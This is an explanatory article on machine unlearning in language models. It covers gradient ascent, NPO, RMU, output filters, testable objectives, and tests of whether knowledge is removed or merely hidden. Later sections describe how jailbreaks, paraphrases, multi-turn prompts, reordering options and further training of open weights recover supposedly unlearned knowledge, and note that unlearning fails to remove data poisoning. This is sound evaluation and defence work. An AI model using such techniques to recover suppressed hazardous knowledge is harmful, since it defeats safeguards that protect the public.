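# What machine unlearning can achieve: removing private data, facts and capabilities from AI models

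## What machine unlearning is and how it changes a trained model

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses the influence of chosen data, or chosen knowledge, without full retraining. A person may want a company to delete her records, a publisher may want its articles out of a language model, and a developer may want a model to be useless to someone planning a biological attack. Retraining without the unwanted material would meet these requests, but training a large model is expensive. Liu (2024) also points out in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that someone would first have to find the material, which might mean every reference to Harry Potter in a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Unlearning methods aim for the same result as retraining, or one close to it, with much less work.

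### Where a language model keeps a fact

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. A loss function turns these probabilities into a single number, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. After training, the developer could delete the text and keep only the weights. If the text mentioned a novelist's birthplace often enough, the weights together produce a high probability for the correct town when the model is asked where the novelist was born, though no single weight represents the town.

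A delete command in a database finds a row by its key and leaves the other rows unchanged. A trained model has no comparable operation, because each weight contributes to a vast number of predictions, and a change that makes one answer less likely shifts others too. The training data may also repeat a fact in many places. Liu gives the example that Joe Biden is the US president, which appeared in news articles, books and casual messages. It is also unclear how much related information should be removed with a fact. Liu asks whether unlearning Biden would include unlearning the colour of his cat.

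Localisation methods try to identify the region of a network's weights that stores a fact, so that unlearning can target it. *SoK*, a review of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions produced unlearning as good as changing the regions a localisation method had picked. This suggests that successful unlearning is poor evidence of having found where a fact is stored, though it does not prove that facts have no location.

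### What counts as success

Researchers cannot locate a fact in a model's weights, so they define successful unlearning by comparison with a retrained model, which is trained from scratch without the examples whose influence should be removed. Those examples are called the forget set. The retain set contains the examples on which the model's behavior should not change.

Exact unlearning gives the same guarantee as retraining without the data. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) strictly require the unlearned weights to have the same probability distribution as the retrained weights, over all the randomness in training. Matching the retrained model's outputs on a finite list of prompts is not enough. Approximate unlearning produces a model similar to the retrained one, with the similarity supported by a statistical bound or only by test results.

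Large language models fit this scheme badly. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that complete retraining is generally infeasible at that scale and that outside auditors cannot see proprietary training data, so there is usually no retrained model to compare with. Facts and capabilities may also derive from records that nobody has identified, and Xu and colleagues warn that a convenient forget set can omit many of those records. It is also unclear what a model should output once a fact has been removed. A language model that no longer identifies Biden as a politician could refuse to answer, guess at random or give a confident wrong answer, and Liu leaves the choice to the practitioner.

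Unlearning can either remove information or suppress it, and the two can look identical to an ordinary user. Removal takes the information out of the model's weights, while suppression stops the model or the system around it from outputting information that may still be in the weights. Ren and colleagues sort the literature by whether a method is meant to remove or suppress information, and they report growing evidence that methods meant for removal often only suppress. One way to tell the difference is a relearning test, which briefly trains the unlearned model and measures whether it recovers supposedly removed knowledge that the training did not cover. Data protection law may call for removal, but suppression may be enough for a chatbot operator who wants to keep harmful instructions from users.

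### From search links to hazardous knowledge

The first demands for deletion concerned search engines. By October 2014, Google had removed 171,183 links after the European Union's highest court recognised a "right to be forgotten". Google could comply because each link is a separate item in its index. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, gives individuals the right to have their personal data erased under certain conditions. Liu thinks the law's drafters did not have machine learning in mind.

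The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang published *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, which examines what happens to data after a system has processed it. A colleague of theirs had lent his laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show "Jeopardy!". News about the show kept appearing on the colleague's phone even after he deleted the search record, because the recommendation system had already used it to infer his interests. Cao and Yang were motivated by privacy and also by security, since an attacker can corrupt a malware detector by slipping false examples into its training data.

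One approach is to rewrite the learning algorithm so that the model depends on its data only through a small number of sums. A naive Bayes spam filter, for example, needs only counts of how often each word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail. To unlearn a message, the operator subtracts its words from the counts and recomputes the model. With Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript, retraining without a polluted sample took over a day, while unlearning it took less than a second. The result is exact, but the method works only for algorithms that can be expressed through such sums. Deep neural networks can't be, and later guarantees for them have mostly required special arrangements during training.

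Work on language models therefore turned to methods without a guarantee. *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) reversed the training step on token sequences that might expose private information, and reported little or no loss of general ability in larger models. It also found that unlearning sequences one after another worked better than unlearning them all at once. In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to erase a model's knowledge of the world of Harry Potter by training it on plausible substitute text. By 2024, researchers were also trying to remove whole fields of hazardous knowledge.

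Much of that work relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced it both to measure such knowledge and to test methods of unlearning it. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. A preprint version has 4,157 questions, and the conference version has 3,668. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Because a public list of weapons recipes would help attackers, the questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous information. They also focus more on offensive knowledge, since much of the surrounding science, such as virology and software vulnerabilities, has both beneficial and harmful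 uses. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biosecurity questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. A high score does not make a model dangerous, because an attacker must combine the knowledge into a working sequence of steps. If the score falls after unlearning, the knowledge could have been suppressed as easily as removed.

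### Gradient ascent

Later methods are usually compared with gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation and representation misdirection. All three are forms of post-training unlearning, which means further training or editing of a finished model. Each starts from the original model and runs ordinary training software with an unusual loss function. Data filtering, by contrast, removes chosen material from the dataset before the model is trained.

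Gradient ascent follows from a simple thought: if lowering the loss on a text taught the model that text, raising the loss should undo the lesson. In practice one minimises the negative of the training loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $D_f$ is the forget set, which consists of prompts $x$ with their answers $y$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the answer given the prompt, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the forget set. Reducing this quantity makes the forget answers less probable.

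The logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling indefinitely. Cutting an answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.09 lowers the loss by 2.3, and cutting it again to 0.009 lowers the loss by another 2.3. The training steps stay just as large long after the answer has become unlikely, and they start to damage everything else the model has learned. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call this catastrophic collapse. They tested unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of question-and-answer pairs about 200 invented authors, using a version of the chat model Llama 2 7B that had learned all of them. When unlearning 1% of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model at the sixth training step and then deteriorated drastically. Stopping early helps, but the best time to stop varied from case to case without a visible pattern.

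The standard remedy is a second term:

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{retain}}$$

The retain term, weighted by $\lambda$, is either the ordinary training loss on the retain set or a measure of how far the model's output probabilities on that set have moved from the original model's. Even so, gradient ascent remains a weak baseline. In a 2023 competition on face-image classifiers, entrants tried to match a secret collection of retrained models. Liu reports scores of about 0.06 for plain gradient ascent, 0.12 for the winner and 0.19 for the retrained models.

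The forget term covers only the exact wording of the forget texts. It does not cover paraphrases or the internal computation that led to the answer. It also treats all the words in those texts alike. In an example from Ren and colleagues, "The author of Watermelon on the Moon was born in 1988", gradient ascent lowers the probability of "was born in" along with that of the date.

### Negative preference optimisation

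Negative preference optimisation (NPO) keeps the aim of gradient ascent and adds a brake. Zhang and colleagues derived it from direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. They treated each forget answer as a rejected one and dropped the preferred half:

$$L_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

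The new term is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the same answer. The fraction starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. As it approaches zero, so does the logarithm, and the loss can fall no further. The positive number $\beta$ controls how soon the loss levels off.

The gradient shows the same thing more directly. It equals the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied, for each example, by

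$$W=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start of unlearning, $W$ is 1, so NPO and gradient ascent take the same step. With $\beta=1$, $W$ falls to about 0.02 once an answer has become a hundred times less likely than it was, and the example then has almost no effect on training. With $\beta=0.1$, $W$ is still about 0.77 at that point, and as $\beta$ goes to zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. NPO slows the drift of the model's weights but doesn't stop it. For a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues proved that the distance from the original weights grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

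On TOFU the difference was large. Zhang and colleagues counted an attempt as meaningful if a statistical test comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one gave a p-value above 0.05. When the task was to unlearn 5% of the authors, only variants of NPO passed. At 10%, NPO with a retain term was the only method that passed while keeping most of the model's general performance, and with retuned weights it passed at 50% and 90%. A pass is a modest achievement, though, because it means only that the test did not detect a difference, and the 1% task involves just two authors and forty questions.

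The retain term protected general ability, and raising its weight from 0 to 2 also improved the match with the retrained model. Above 2, the match got worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain text preserves the form of an answer while the forget term changes its content. Consistent with this, NPO with a retain term produced fluent sentences that followed the usual pattern but had the wrong details, whereas gradient ascent tends to produce repetition or gibberish.

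NPO has the same limitation as gradient ascent, because its forget term applies only to the listed answers to the listed prompts. The term also weakens as those answers become less likely, so once they are improbable, it barely changes the model, even if the network still encodes other information about the subject.

### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which later papers credit to Li and colleagues, works inside the network instead of at its output. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, its activations, which the next layer takes as input. RMU changes the weights so that, at one chosen layer, forget text produces meaningless activations:

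$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{x_f\in D_f}\big\|h_\theta(x_f)-c\,u\big\|^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r\in D_r}\big\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_r)\big\|^2$$

In this formula, $h_\theta(x)$ is the activations of the model being trained at the chosen layer, and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ is those of the frozen original. The vector $u$ has length 1 and a random direction chosen before training starts. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) specifies that its elements come from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The number $c$ sets the length of the target vector. The first term moves the activations on forget text towards that single fixed target. The second term keeps the activations on retain text, drawn from $D_r$, close to those of the original model, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of this term.

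Li and colleagues collected biology papers from the PubMed database and security documents from GitHub as a forget set. The retain set was Wikitext, which is general encyclopaedia text. They had also prepared retain sets closer to each subject, but the method worked better when the retain set differed clearly from the forget set, because the model relearned the unwanted material from similar text.

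*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) examines why meaningless activations lead to bad answers. It shows theoretically that the steering lowers the model's confidence in its next tokens, so the model produces wrong or nonsensical text. It also reports that RMU works less well at middle and later layers. Ren and colleagues attribute this to activations growing with depth, so that a target of fixed length no longer fits them. Dang and colleagues' variant, Adaptive RMU, scales the target to the length of the original activations on each forget example.

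In their preprint, Li and colleagues use a method called CUT, which replaces RMU's random vector with a direction computed from two prompts. CUT takes the model's activations for a prompt that casts it as a novice in a subject, subtracts those for a prompt that casts it as an expert, and pushes the activations for forget text in the resulting direction. With CUT, the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the WMDP biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity questions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic subjects, accuracy fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. This average includes some collateral damage, the loss of knowledge or skill that was meant to be kept. Scores on introductory virology and computer security dropped sharply, while those on college biology held up.

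RMU leaves most of the network unchanged. Li and colleagues computed the loss at one layer and updated only that layer and the two before it, which saved memory and let them apply the method to a model with 34 billion weights. Whatever the other layers contribute to the hazardous knowledge is therefore still there. Ren and colleagues accordingly class RMU as a method designed to suppress knowledge, and gradient ascent and NPO as methods that aim to remove it.

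### What researchers use in 2026

Xu and colleagues, whose survey covers research up to August 2026, still treat NPO and RMU as the representative methods for outputs and activations, respectively. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) trains on the WMDP texts with Wikitext as the retain set, and reports lower WMDP scores and slightly higher MMLU scores than RMU on two small models. Researchers who use RMU now adjust more of its settings. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) tunes the target layer, the layers to update and the length of the target vector independently.

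A second generation of methods has followed these two. SimNPO modifies NPO to account for answer length. In matched tests on TOFU that Xu and colleagues cite, it ranks above RMU on a combined score for memorisation, privacy and general usefulness, although RMU suppresses memorised answers more strongly. PISCES uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features, to find and edit the directions in the weights associated with a concept. It preserved related knowledge and resisted relearning better than the methods it was compared with, but it misses any feature that the autoencoder failed to isolate, and it doesn't edit the network's attention weights. ReGLU restricts the update to a small set of added weights and steers it away from directions that matter for the retain set. On Zephyr-7B, it lowered the average WMDP score for biology and cybersecurity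 to 35.1%, against 38.1% for a comparable method, while keeping at least 95% of the original MMLU performance. These results don't produce a single ranking. In the TOFU comparison, a method related to plain gradient ascent scores higher than SimNPO when privacy is left out of the score.

### Filters around an unchanged model

An operator can also leave the weights unchanged and add an output filter, a separate program that checks the model's text and blocks or replaces anything on a forbidden subject. Some filters act while the model is generating its answer. Ren and colleagues describe one in which a classifier decides whether a prompt concerns the forget set. If it does, the program looks up the closest forbidden answer, extracts its key phrases and stops the model from producing them. Another version trains a small assistant model on the forget set and subtracts its token scores from the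 main model's, which cancels the answers that both would have given.

The crudest method related to filtering is to tell the model to pretend it doesn't know something. According to Liu, this works best for famous subjects. To hide an obscure person's address, the operator would have to put the address in the instruction, and it might leak from there.

A filter is suppression by definition. It does no collateral damage to the model's weights, and an operator can extend it to a new request without more training, but it wrongly blocks some answers and adds some computation. It works only as long as every user has to go through the operator's system. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose developer has published its weights, can train it further and run it without the filter.

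## Writing an objective that can be tested

The purpose of the work determines whether a filter is enough or the weights have to change, so someone has to decide what specifically the work should achieve, and what the best possible outcome would be, before choosing a method. An outsider could check an aim such as "Stop the model from giving out phone numbers that were accidentally included in its training data." If the aim were "Make the model safe", two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the work had succeeded.

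The word "unlearning" does little to define the objective. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should reserve it for removing the influence of a precisely listed set of training data, with a retrained model as the baseline. Many projects that use the word are instead setting a policy on what the model may say, and somebody has to choose the policy's limits. A request to forget bomb-making leaves open whether the model may still explain the relevant chemistry, and a request to forget that Paris is the capital of France leaves open whether it may still place the Eiffel Tower in the French capital. "Forget Stephen King" could refer to his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the film versions. Aslam, Khosrowi and Nagshi, in *Learning to Unlearn, Failing to Forget?*, make a similar complaint from ethics and epistemology that it is unclear whether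 the technical methods and ethical goals of unlearning are aligned. The broad use of the word is probably too common to reverse, so the objective itself has to be precise.

### The five parts

A testable objective specifies what to remove, what to compare the result with, which adversary the removal must withstand, how much collateral damage to allow, and what evidence to accept.

The target is the information or ability to be removed. Qiu and colleagues report that most requests concern particular text sequences, and that researchers usually turn a request about a person or other entity into a set of texts about it. Those texts can leave out much of the target. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, distinguish observed information, which the model saw during training, from latent information, which it can derive from what it saw. If the training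 data contain the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567", the number is observed information. If one document mentions Carlos going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia, then Carlos's presence in Philadelphia on Thursday is latent information. Bogen and colleagues also describe higher-order concepts, such as "Spiderman" or mathematical reasoning, which combine a great deal of observed and latent information. They admit that the line between latent information and a concept is somewhat arbitrary.

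The target may also be stored outside the model. Many chatbots look up documents in an index or keep notes on earlier conversations, and Xu and colleagues point out that these stores can retain a fact or reintroduce it after the model has changed. An objective should therefore list the stores that the operator can change and inspect, and name any others that may hold a copy.

The standard of comparison describes a successful result. It can be the behaviour of a retrained model, or a rule the operator has chosen, such as "never gives a private phone number".

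The adversary is anyone who might try to recover the information. Someone who can only chat with the model can rephrase a question, switch languages or try a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass the model's restrictions. Someone who has the weights can also train the model further, store its weights at lower precision or manipulate its activations. According to Yoon and colleagues, researchers have recovered supposedly forgotten content with both kinds of access.

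Xu and colleagues measure collateral damage in two ways. They test how well the model performs the tasks it should still do well, and separately how far its behaviour has changed on matters outside the target. A model could keep its average exam score and still lose everything it knew about Susan's home town.

Xu and colleagues also give a rule for combining the evidence. An unlearned model passes only if

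$$V_{p,a,h}\le\epsilon_p,\qquad Q_h\ge\eta,\qquad D_h\le\kappa$$

Here $V_{p,a,h}$ measures how much of the target's influence remains along route $p$, such as a chat answer or a document index, for an adversary with access $a$, at time $h$ after unlearning. $Q_h$ is the score on retained tasks and $D_h$ is the change in behaviour outside the target. The other three symbols are limits, which the evaluator must fix before judging the result. The conditions must hold for every listed route, kind of access and time, so a good result on one test can't make up for a bad result on another. A model that withholds a phone number in English but gives it in French fails, whatever its average score. If a test is missing, the claim is unsupported, so a developer can't pass by testing less.

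### Five mismatches between aims and methods

Bogen and colleagues describe five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do. They base these on reasoning about how models work and offer few measurements, but the list is a good guide to where an objective is likely to be vague.

Suppressing a model's outputs is not a substitute for removing training data. If a law requires a company to remove a record from its training data, hiding the record from users would probably not comply. A filter can even depend on keeping the information it hides. To block pictures of Spiderman, it has to recognise Spiderman, and to block a phone number, the operator may have to keep the number on file. The standard of comparison therefore has to specify whether the goal is removal or suppression.

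Removing training data does not guarantee that the output disappears, either. A model retrained without Susan's phone number has still learned what phone numbers look like and could generate hers. A model retrained without any copyrighted image of Spiderman could still draw something very like him from the remaining material. The second case is more worrying because many of the remaining pictures may lead the model to the same red and blue figure, whereas a blind guess at a seven-digit number has a one in ten million chance of being right, even when the area code is known. The difficulty is in choosing the objective's target. If the developer removes only the obvious images, the model may still be able to draw Spiderman. Removing everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form would probably prevent that, but it would also remove far more than the developer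 intended.

A model is also not equivalent to its outputs, although most evaluations prompt a model and measure its responses. Bogen and colleagues imagine a model retrained without one person's records but with those of many similar people. If a user enters the person's address and demographic details, the model can combine them with what it learned about the others to infer the person's health. A user can also paste removed material into the prompt, and the model can then reason about it as if it had never been removed. Evaluations therefore need to include prompts that supply helpful context. Answers to a fixed list of questions can't establish what the weights contain, even if none of them reveal the removed material.

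Unlearning can make some outputs less likely, but it can't control how people use the rest. A user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule may need only an explanation of one chemical reaction, which is harmless by itself. The objective therefore has to specify what the adversary already knows as well as what access they have.

Finally, removing a set of facts may change the answers to questions that seem unrelated, and suppressing Spiderman is likely to block lawful parodies and other superheroes in similar colours. The limit on collateral damage therefore has to cover subjects that nobody meant to change, and the tests have to include some of them.

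### Why retraining suits records better than concepts

When the forget set is a list of records, the retrained model gives a definite standard. Yoon and colleagues write the requirement for approximate unlearning as

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

$\Theta'$ is the unlearned model and $\Theta_R$ is the model retrained on the remaining data. $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution of each model that results from randomness in training. $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures the distance between the two distributions, and $\tau$ is the tolerance. Developers may choose the measure and the tolerance, but the baseline is always the retrained model.

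This baseline settles some hard cases. Suppose a company trained a model on machine-written solutions to mathematics problems without permission, and now has to unlearn them. A model that refuses those particular problems may still have the general skill that the solutions taught. Yoon and colleagues say the unlearned model may keep as much of this skill as the retrained model has, and should lose the rest.

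A concept has no such list. A developer who wants a model without Spiderman can leave out the copyrighted images, but still has to decide whether to leave out photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. Each decision produces a different retrained model, so the developer cannot use retraining to find out which decision was right. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse but did include people's own photographs of him, and the model can produce pictures that a court might find substantially similar to the character. CommonCanvas therefore fully meets the objective of excluding the copyrighted images, but fails the objective of removing Mickey Mouse.

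Even for records, comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one needs some care. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) relays two objections. Thudi and colleagues showed theoretically that training on two datasets that share no examples can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so reaching the retrained model's weights does not prove that the data's influence has gone. Goel and colleagues argued that retraining with different settings can lead to a different distribution of models, so failing to match one retrained model does not prove that the influence remains. These objections count against relying on a single retrained model or comparing only weights, but they do not make it less clear which records to remove.

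Choosing a benchmark also means choosing a standard for success. Yoon and colleagues found papers that used TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, but left out its comparison with a retrained model and counted a failure to reproduce the original answers as success. WMDP has no such comparison, only a score that should fall. MUSE, another benchmark for language models, uses both approaches. It compares privacy leakage with that of a retrained model, but treats lower scores for memorised text and knowledge as better.

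### Removing bias, resolving confusion and protecting privacy

Kurmanji and colleagues were early to argue that the measure of unlearning should depend on its purpose. If a developer wants to remove a bias, the labels in the forget set record behaviour that the model should never show, so the best result is the highest possible error on them. If wrong labels have made the model confuse two classes of image, the developer tests whether it still confuses them. If the purpose is privacy, the error on the deleted examples should be only as high as that of a model retrained without them, because an unusually high error can reveal which examples were deleted.

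They demonstrated this on small image classifiers with a method called SCRUB, which trains a copy of the original model to move away from the original's predictions on the forget set while staying close to them on the retain set. In the confusion experiment, they gave wrong labels to 100 training images, 50 in each of two classes. On average, the original classifier then confused the two classes on 92.0 test images, a retrained classifier on 18.3, and a classifier treated with SCRUB on 19.7.

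Raising the error could make privacy worse. Kurmanji and colleagues ran a membership inference attack, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether particular examples were in its training data. The attacker had to separate deleted images from images the model had never seen, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Unlearning part of a class made the deleted images easier to identify, raising the attacker's accuracy from 65.3% with the original classifier to 78.0% with the unlearned one.

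Their remedy, which they call rewinding, saves copies of the model during unlearning. It then measures the final model's error on fresh examples of the same kind as the forget set, and returns to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure. Rewinding cut the attacker's accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 54.0% for a retrained model. The problem appeared in only one of the four settings, and the figures can't be carried over to language models, but they do show that the best score for one purpose can be bad for another.

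Unlearning can also serve security, by removing the effects of training data that an attacker has corrupted. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested several practical methods of approximate unlearning on models trained on such data and found that the attack's effects remained. An objective for this purpose has to measure those effects directly.

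### What the model should say instead

After unlearning, a classifier still has to label the image it unlearned, and a language model still has to reply to questions about the removed material. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) includes the reply in the unlearning target. It argues that earlier methods specified neither the scope of unlearning nor how the model should behave afterwards, and that specifying a coherent response keeps the model from producing gibberish. Gibberish also harms privacy, because anyone who tries enough names can see which ones trigger it.

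A refusal is easy to recognise in a test. In the same paper, a language model writes refusals that give a reason and offer a constructive alternative, without using any content from the question. Refusing to explain bomb-making reveals nothing, because everyone expects that restriction, but refusing to discuss a private person might reveal something about them. If a model guesses freely about invented names but declines to discuss Susan, an observer can infer that somebody asked for her data to be deleted and that the model had data about her.

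"I don't know" is less conspicuous if the model gives the same reply about people who never appeared in its training data. It may also be untrue if the information was only suppressed. Both replies do well on ROUGE, a common measure of how much of a reference answer's wording the model reproduces, because they reproduce little of it. Yoon and colleagues warn that a blanket refusal can push this score towards zero while making the model behave less like the retrained one, which might still give a partly correct answer.

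A plausible guess looks like the model's other answers, but it can itself cause harm. A made-up phone number may belong to a stranger. Bogen and colleagues note that an incorrect inference about someone's health may still violate that person's privacy.

The remaining choice is to answer as a model that never saw the data would. This is the best choice for private records, because the reply then reveals nothing about the deletion. The reply might occasionally be correct, if the answer follows from data that the model was allowed to keep. Training such a model to find out what it would say is too expensive. Rewinding suggests measuring how the existing model answers questions about comparable people whose details were never in the training data, and aiming for the same behaviour. This approach is less suitable for dangerous skills, because a model that had read little virology might offer half-correct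 instructions, and most operators would prefer a refusal.

### Two requests worked through

The table shows the five parts for two requests, one to remove a private person's phone number and the other to remove the ability to assist with dangerous virology. The test details are illustrative.

| Part of the objective | Susan's phone number | Dangerous virology |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Every training passage that links Susan to her number, and any copies in the document index or conversation memory. Public facts about her stay. | A few items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus. No agreed list beyond these. |
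| Standard | A model trained without those passages; in practice, the model's behaviour towards people whose numbers it never saw. | No retrained model, and no agreed level of harmless help. |
| Adversary | A chat user who knows her name, town and employer. If the weights are public, also someone who can train the model. | Anyone from a novice to a trained biologist, with chat access or the weights. What they already know is open-ended. |
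| Limit on damage | A set margin on general exams and on questions about other people in her town. | A set margin on general exams. How much virology should survive is undecided. |
| Evidence | Her number ranks no higher among made-up numbers than unseen people's numbers do. A relearning test if the weights are public. | Scores on WMDP, which stand in for the ability. |

The objective of removing Susan's phone number can be specified almost completely. The operator can search the training data for the digits, though the search could miss an unusual format or a number spelled out in words. For the main test, the evaluator asks for Susan's number in many wordings and languages, and ranks the real number by probability among 999 made-up numbers with the same area code. The area code has to match because a model that has learned her town might reasonably give local numbers a higher probability.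 The evaluator then repeats the test for people whose numbers were never in the training data. If Susan's number consistently ranks higher than theirs, the model still links it to her. When asked for her number, the model should reply as it does for those other people, probably by saying that it doesn't know.

The target of the virology request is hard to define. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) identifies dual-use knowledge as a limit on what unlearning can do for safety, and Bogen and colleagues explain that much dangerous information can be derived from harmless material. Someone could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, but few people would want a model that had lost all of high-school chemistry.

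Collateral damage from unlearning can't be identified unless the objective defines where the target knowledge ends. Li and colleagues' unlearned model lost much of its score on introductory virology, but the objective doesn't specify whether that knowledge was meant to be removed.

The standard is missing too, because the risk depends on the user as well as the model. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's scheme for classifying dangerous capabilities, defined high risk by what the model would enable people to do. One criterion was whether it gave anyone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, meaningfully improved help in creating a threat. Testing against such a standard would mean comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and someone would first have to decide how much extra help is acceptable.

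A developer can fill in all five parts for a narrower aim, such as bringing accuracy on the WMDP biology questions close to guessing, for users with chat access only, while college biology scores fall by no more than a set margin. This objective is testable, but meeting it would show only that the model does badly on a set of multiple-choice questions. Bogen and colleagues observe that such questions do not test whether a model can reason about hazardous material that a user supplies in the prompt.

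## Checking whether knowledge is gone or only hidden

A model that meets the narrow virology objective scores close to chance on the WMDP biology questions, whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only suppressed it. Evaluators try to distinguish the two with tests that range from asking the model a question to training it again. Recovering the knowledge is usually stronger evidence than failing to recover it. If a model produces a private ten-digit phone number that it could hardly have guessed, the number was in its weights. If it doesn't, a different test might still recover the number.

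### Direct questions

A tester can ask for the information directly, either in the form the developer used during unlearning or as a standard multiple-choice question. Anyone with chat access can run this test. A pass shows that the model doesn't give the answer to that prompt, which may be all that a chatbot's operator has promised. It doesn't show how the model would respond to different wording, or whether the information has been removed or only suppressed.

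A low multiple-choice score can also be a sign that unlearning damaged more than its target. *SHRED* (2026) estimates that a model could have learned to answer at most 46.1% of the WMDP cybersecurity questions from the usual forget texts. That is the share of questions whose correct answer has a keyword in common with those texts, and it is an upper limit because the same word can occur in unrelated material. If a method erased exactly what the forget texts teach, Zephyr-7B's score on the cybersecurity questions would fall from 42.9% to about 35%, assuming that it had done equally well on questions with and without a match. After unlearning with CUT it scored 24.9%, so the method probably disrupted much more than the contents of the forget texts.

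Fixed lists of questions are just as weak at detecting collateral damage. In *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and Fleming (2025) looked for questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. In the worst case, the unlearned model gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to 98.7% of their test cases. They conclude that standard benchmarks are not enough to check what a model has kept.

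### Reworded questions and adversarial prompts

In the next test, the evaluator asks for the same information in other ways, by paraphrasing the question, changing its format or language, spreading it over several turns of conversation, or trying jailbreaks. If the model still fails to answer, the forgetting extends beyond the wording used in training. But the evaluator can't try every wording, so a pass covers only the kinds of prompt tested.

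Reordering the options in a multiple-choice question can reveal knowledge that seemed to be gone. In *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), researchers trained LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on several orderings of each question's options. They then made it unlearn some questions in their original order. Of the science questions that the unlearned models got wrong in that order, they answered 25% correctly in every other order the researchers tried. A retrained model did so for 6%, so general knowledge and luck explain only a small part of the effect. On a second set of questions, there was little difference between the unlearned models (9%) and the retrained model (7%).

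Adversarial prompts recover more unlearned information than paraphrases do. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) compares its own method with three others and reports the worst case for each type of prompt. With NPO plus a retain term, paraphrases recovered 39.6% of the target information, conversations over several turns 45.2%, and jailbreaks 53.6%. The paper's own method had the lowest rates, at 27.8%, 31.8% and 38.4%. That advantage needs independent confirmation because the method's inventors reported it, but for all four methods, jailbreaks recovered the most and paraphrases the least. Varying the randomness with which the model picks its next token also recovered more than paraphrasing did, so testing one answer per question is not enough.

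Microsoft Research published a stress test of this kind in November 2026. In *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues report that standard tests can suggest successful forgetting, but that the results changed when they altered the questions and used strategic prompts. *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reports that supposedly forgotten facts were recovered in up to 84.3% of tests. That figure is the worst result, not a typical one, but it is high enough to show that direct questions alone cannot establish that a model has forgotten something.

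### The probability of the correct answer

A model's reply doesn't show whether the correct answer was almost as probable as the one it gave, but an evaluator who can read the token probabilities can check. One version of this test compares the probability of the correct answer with those of several wrong ones. If the correct answer is no longer clearly more probable, the outputs give no evidence that the model retains the knowledge. The knowledge could still be present in earlier layers or reappear after further training.

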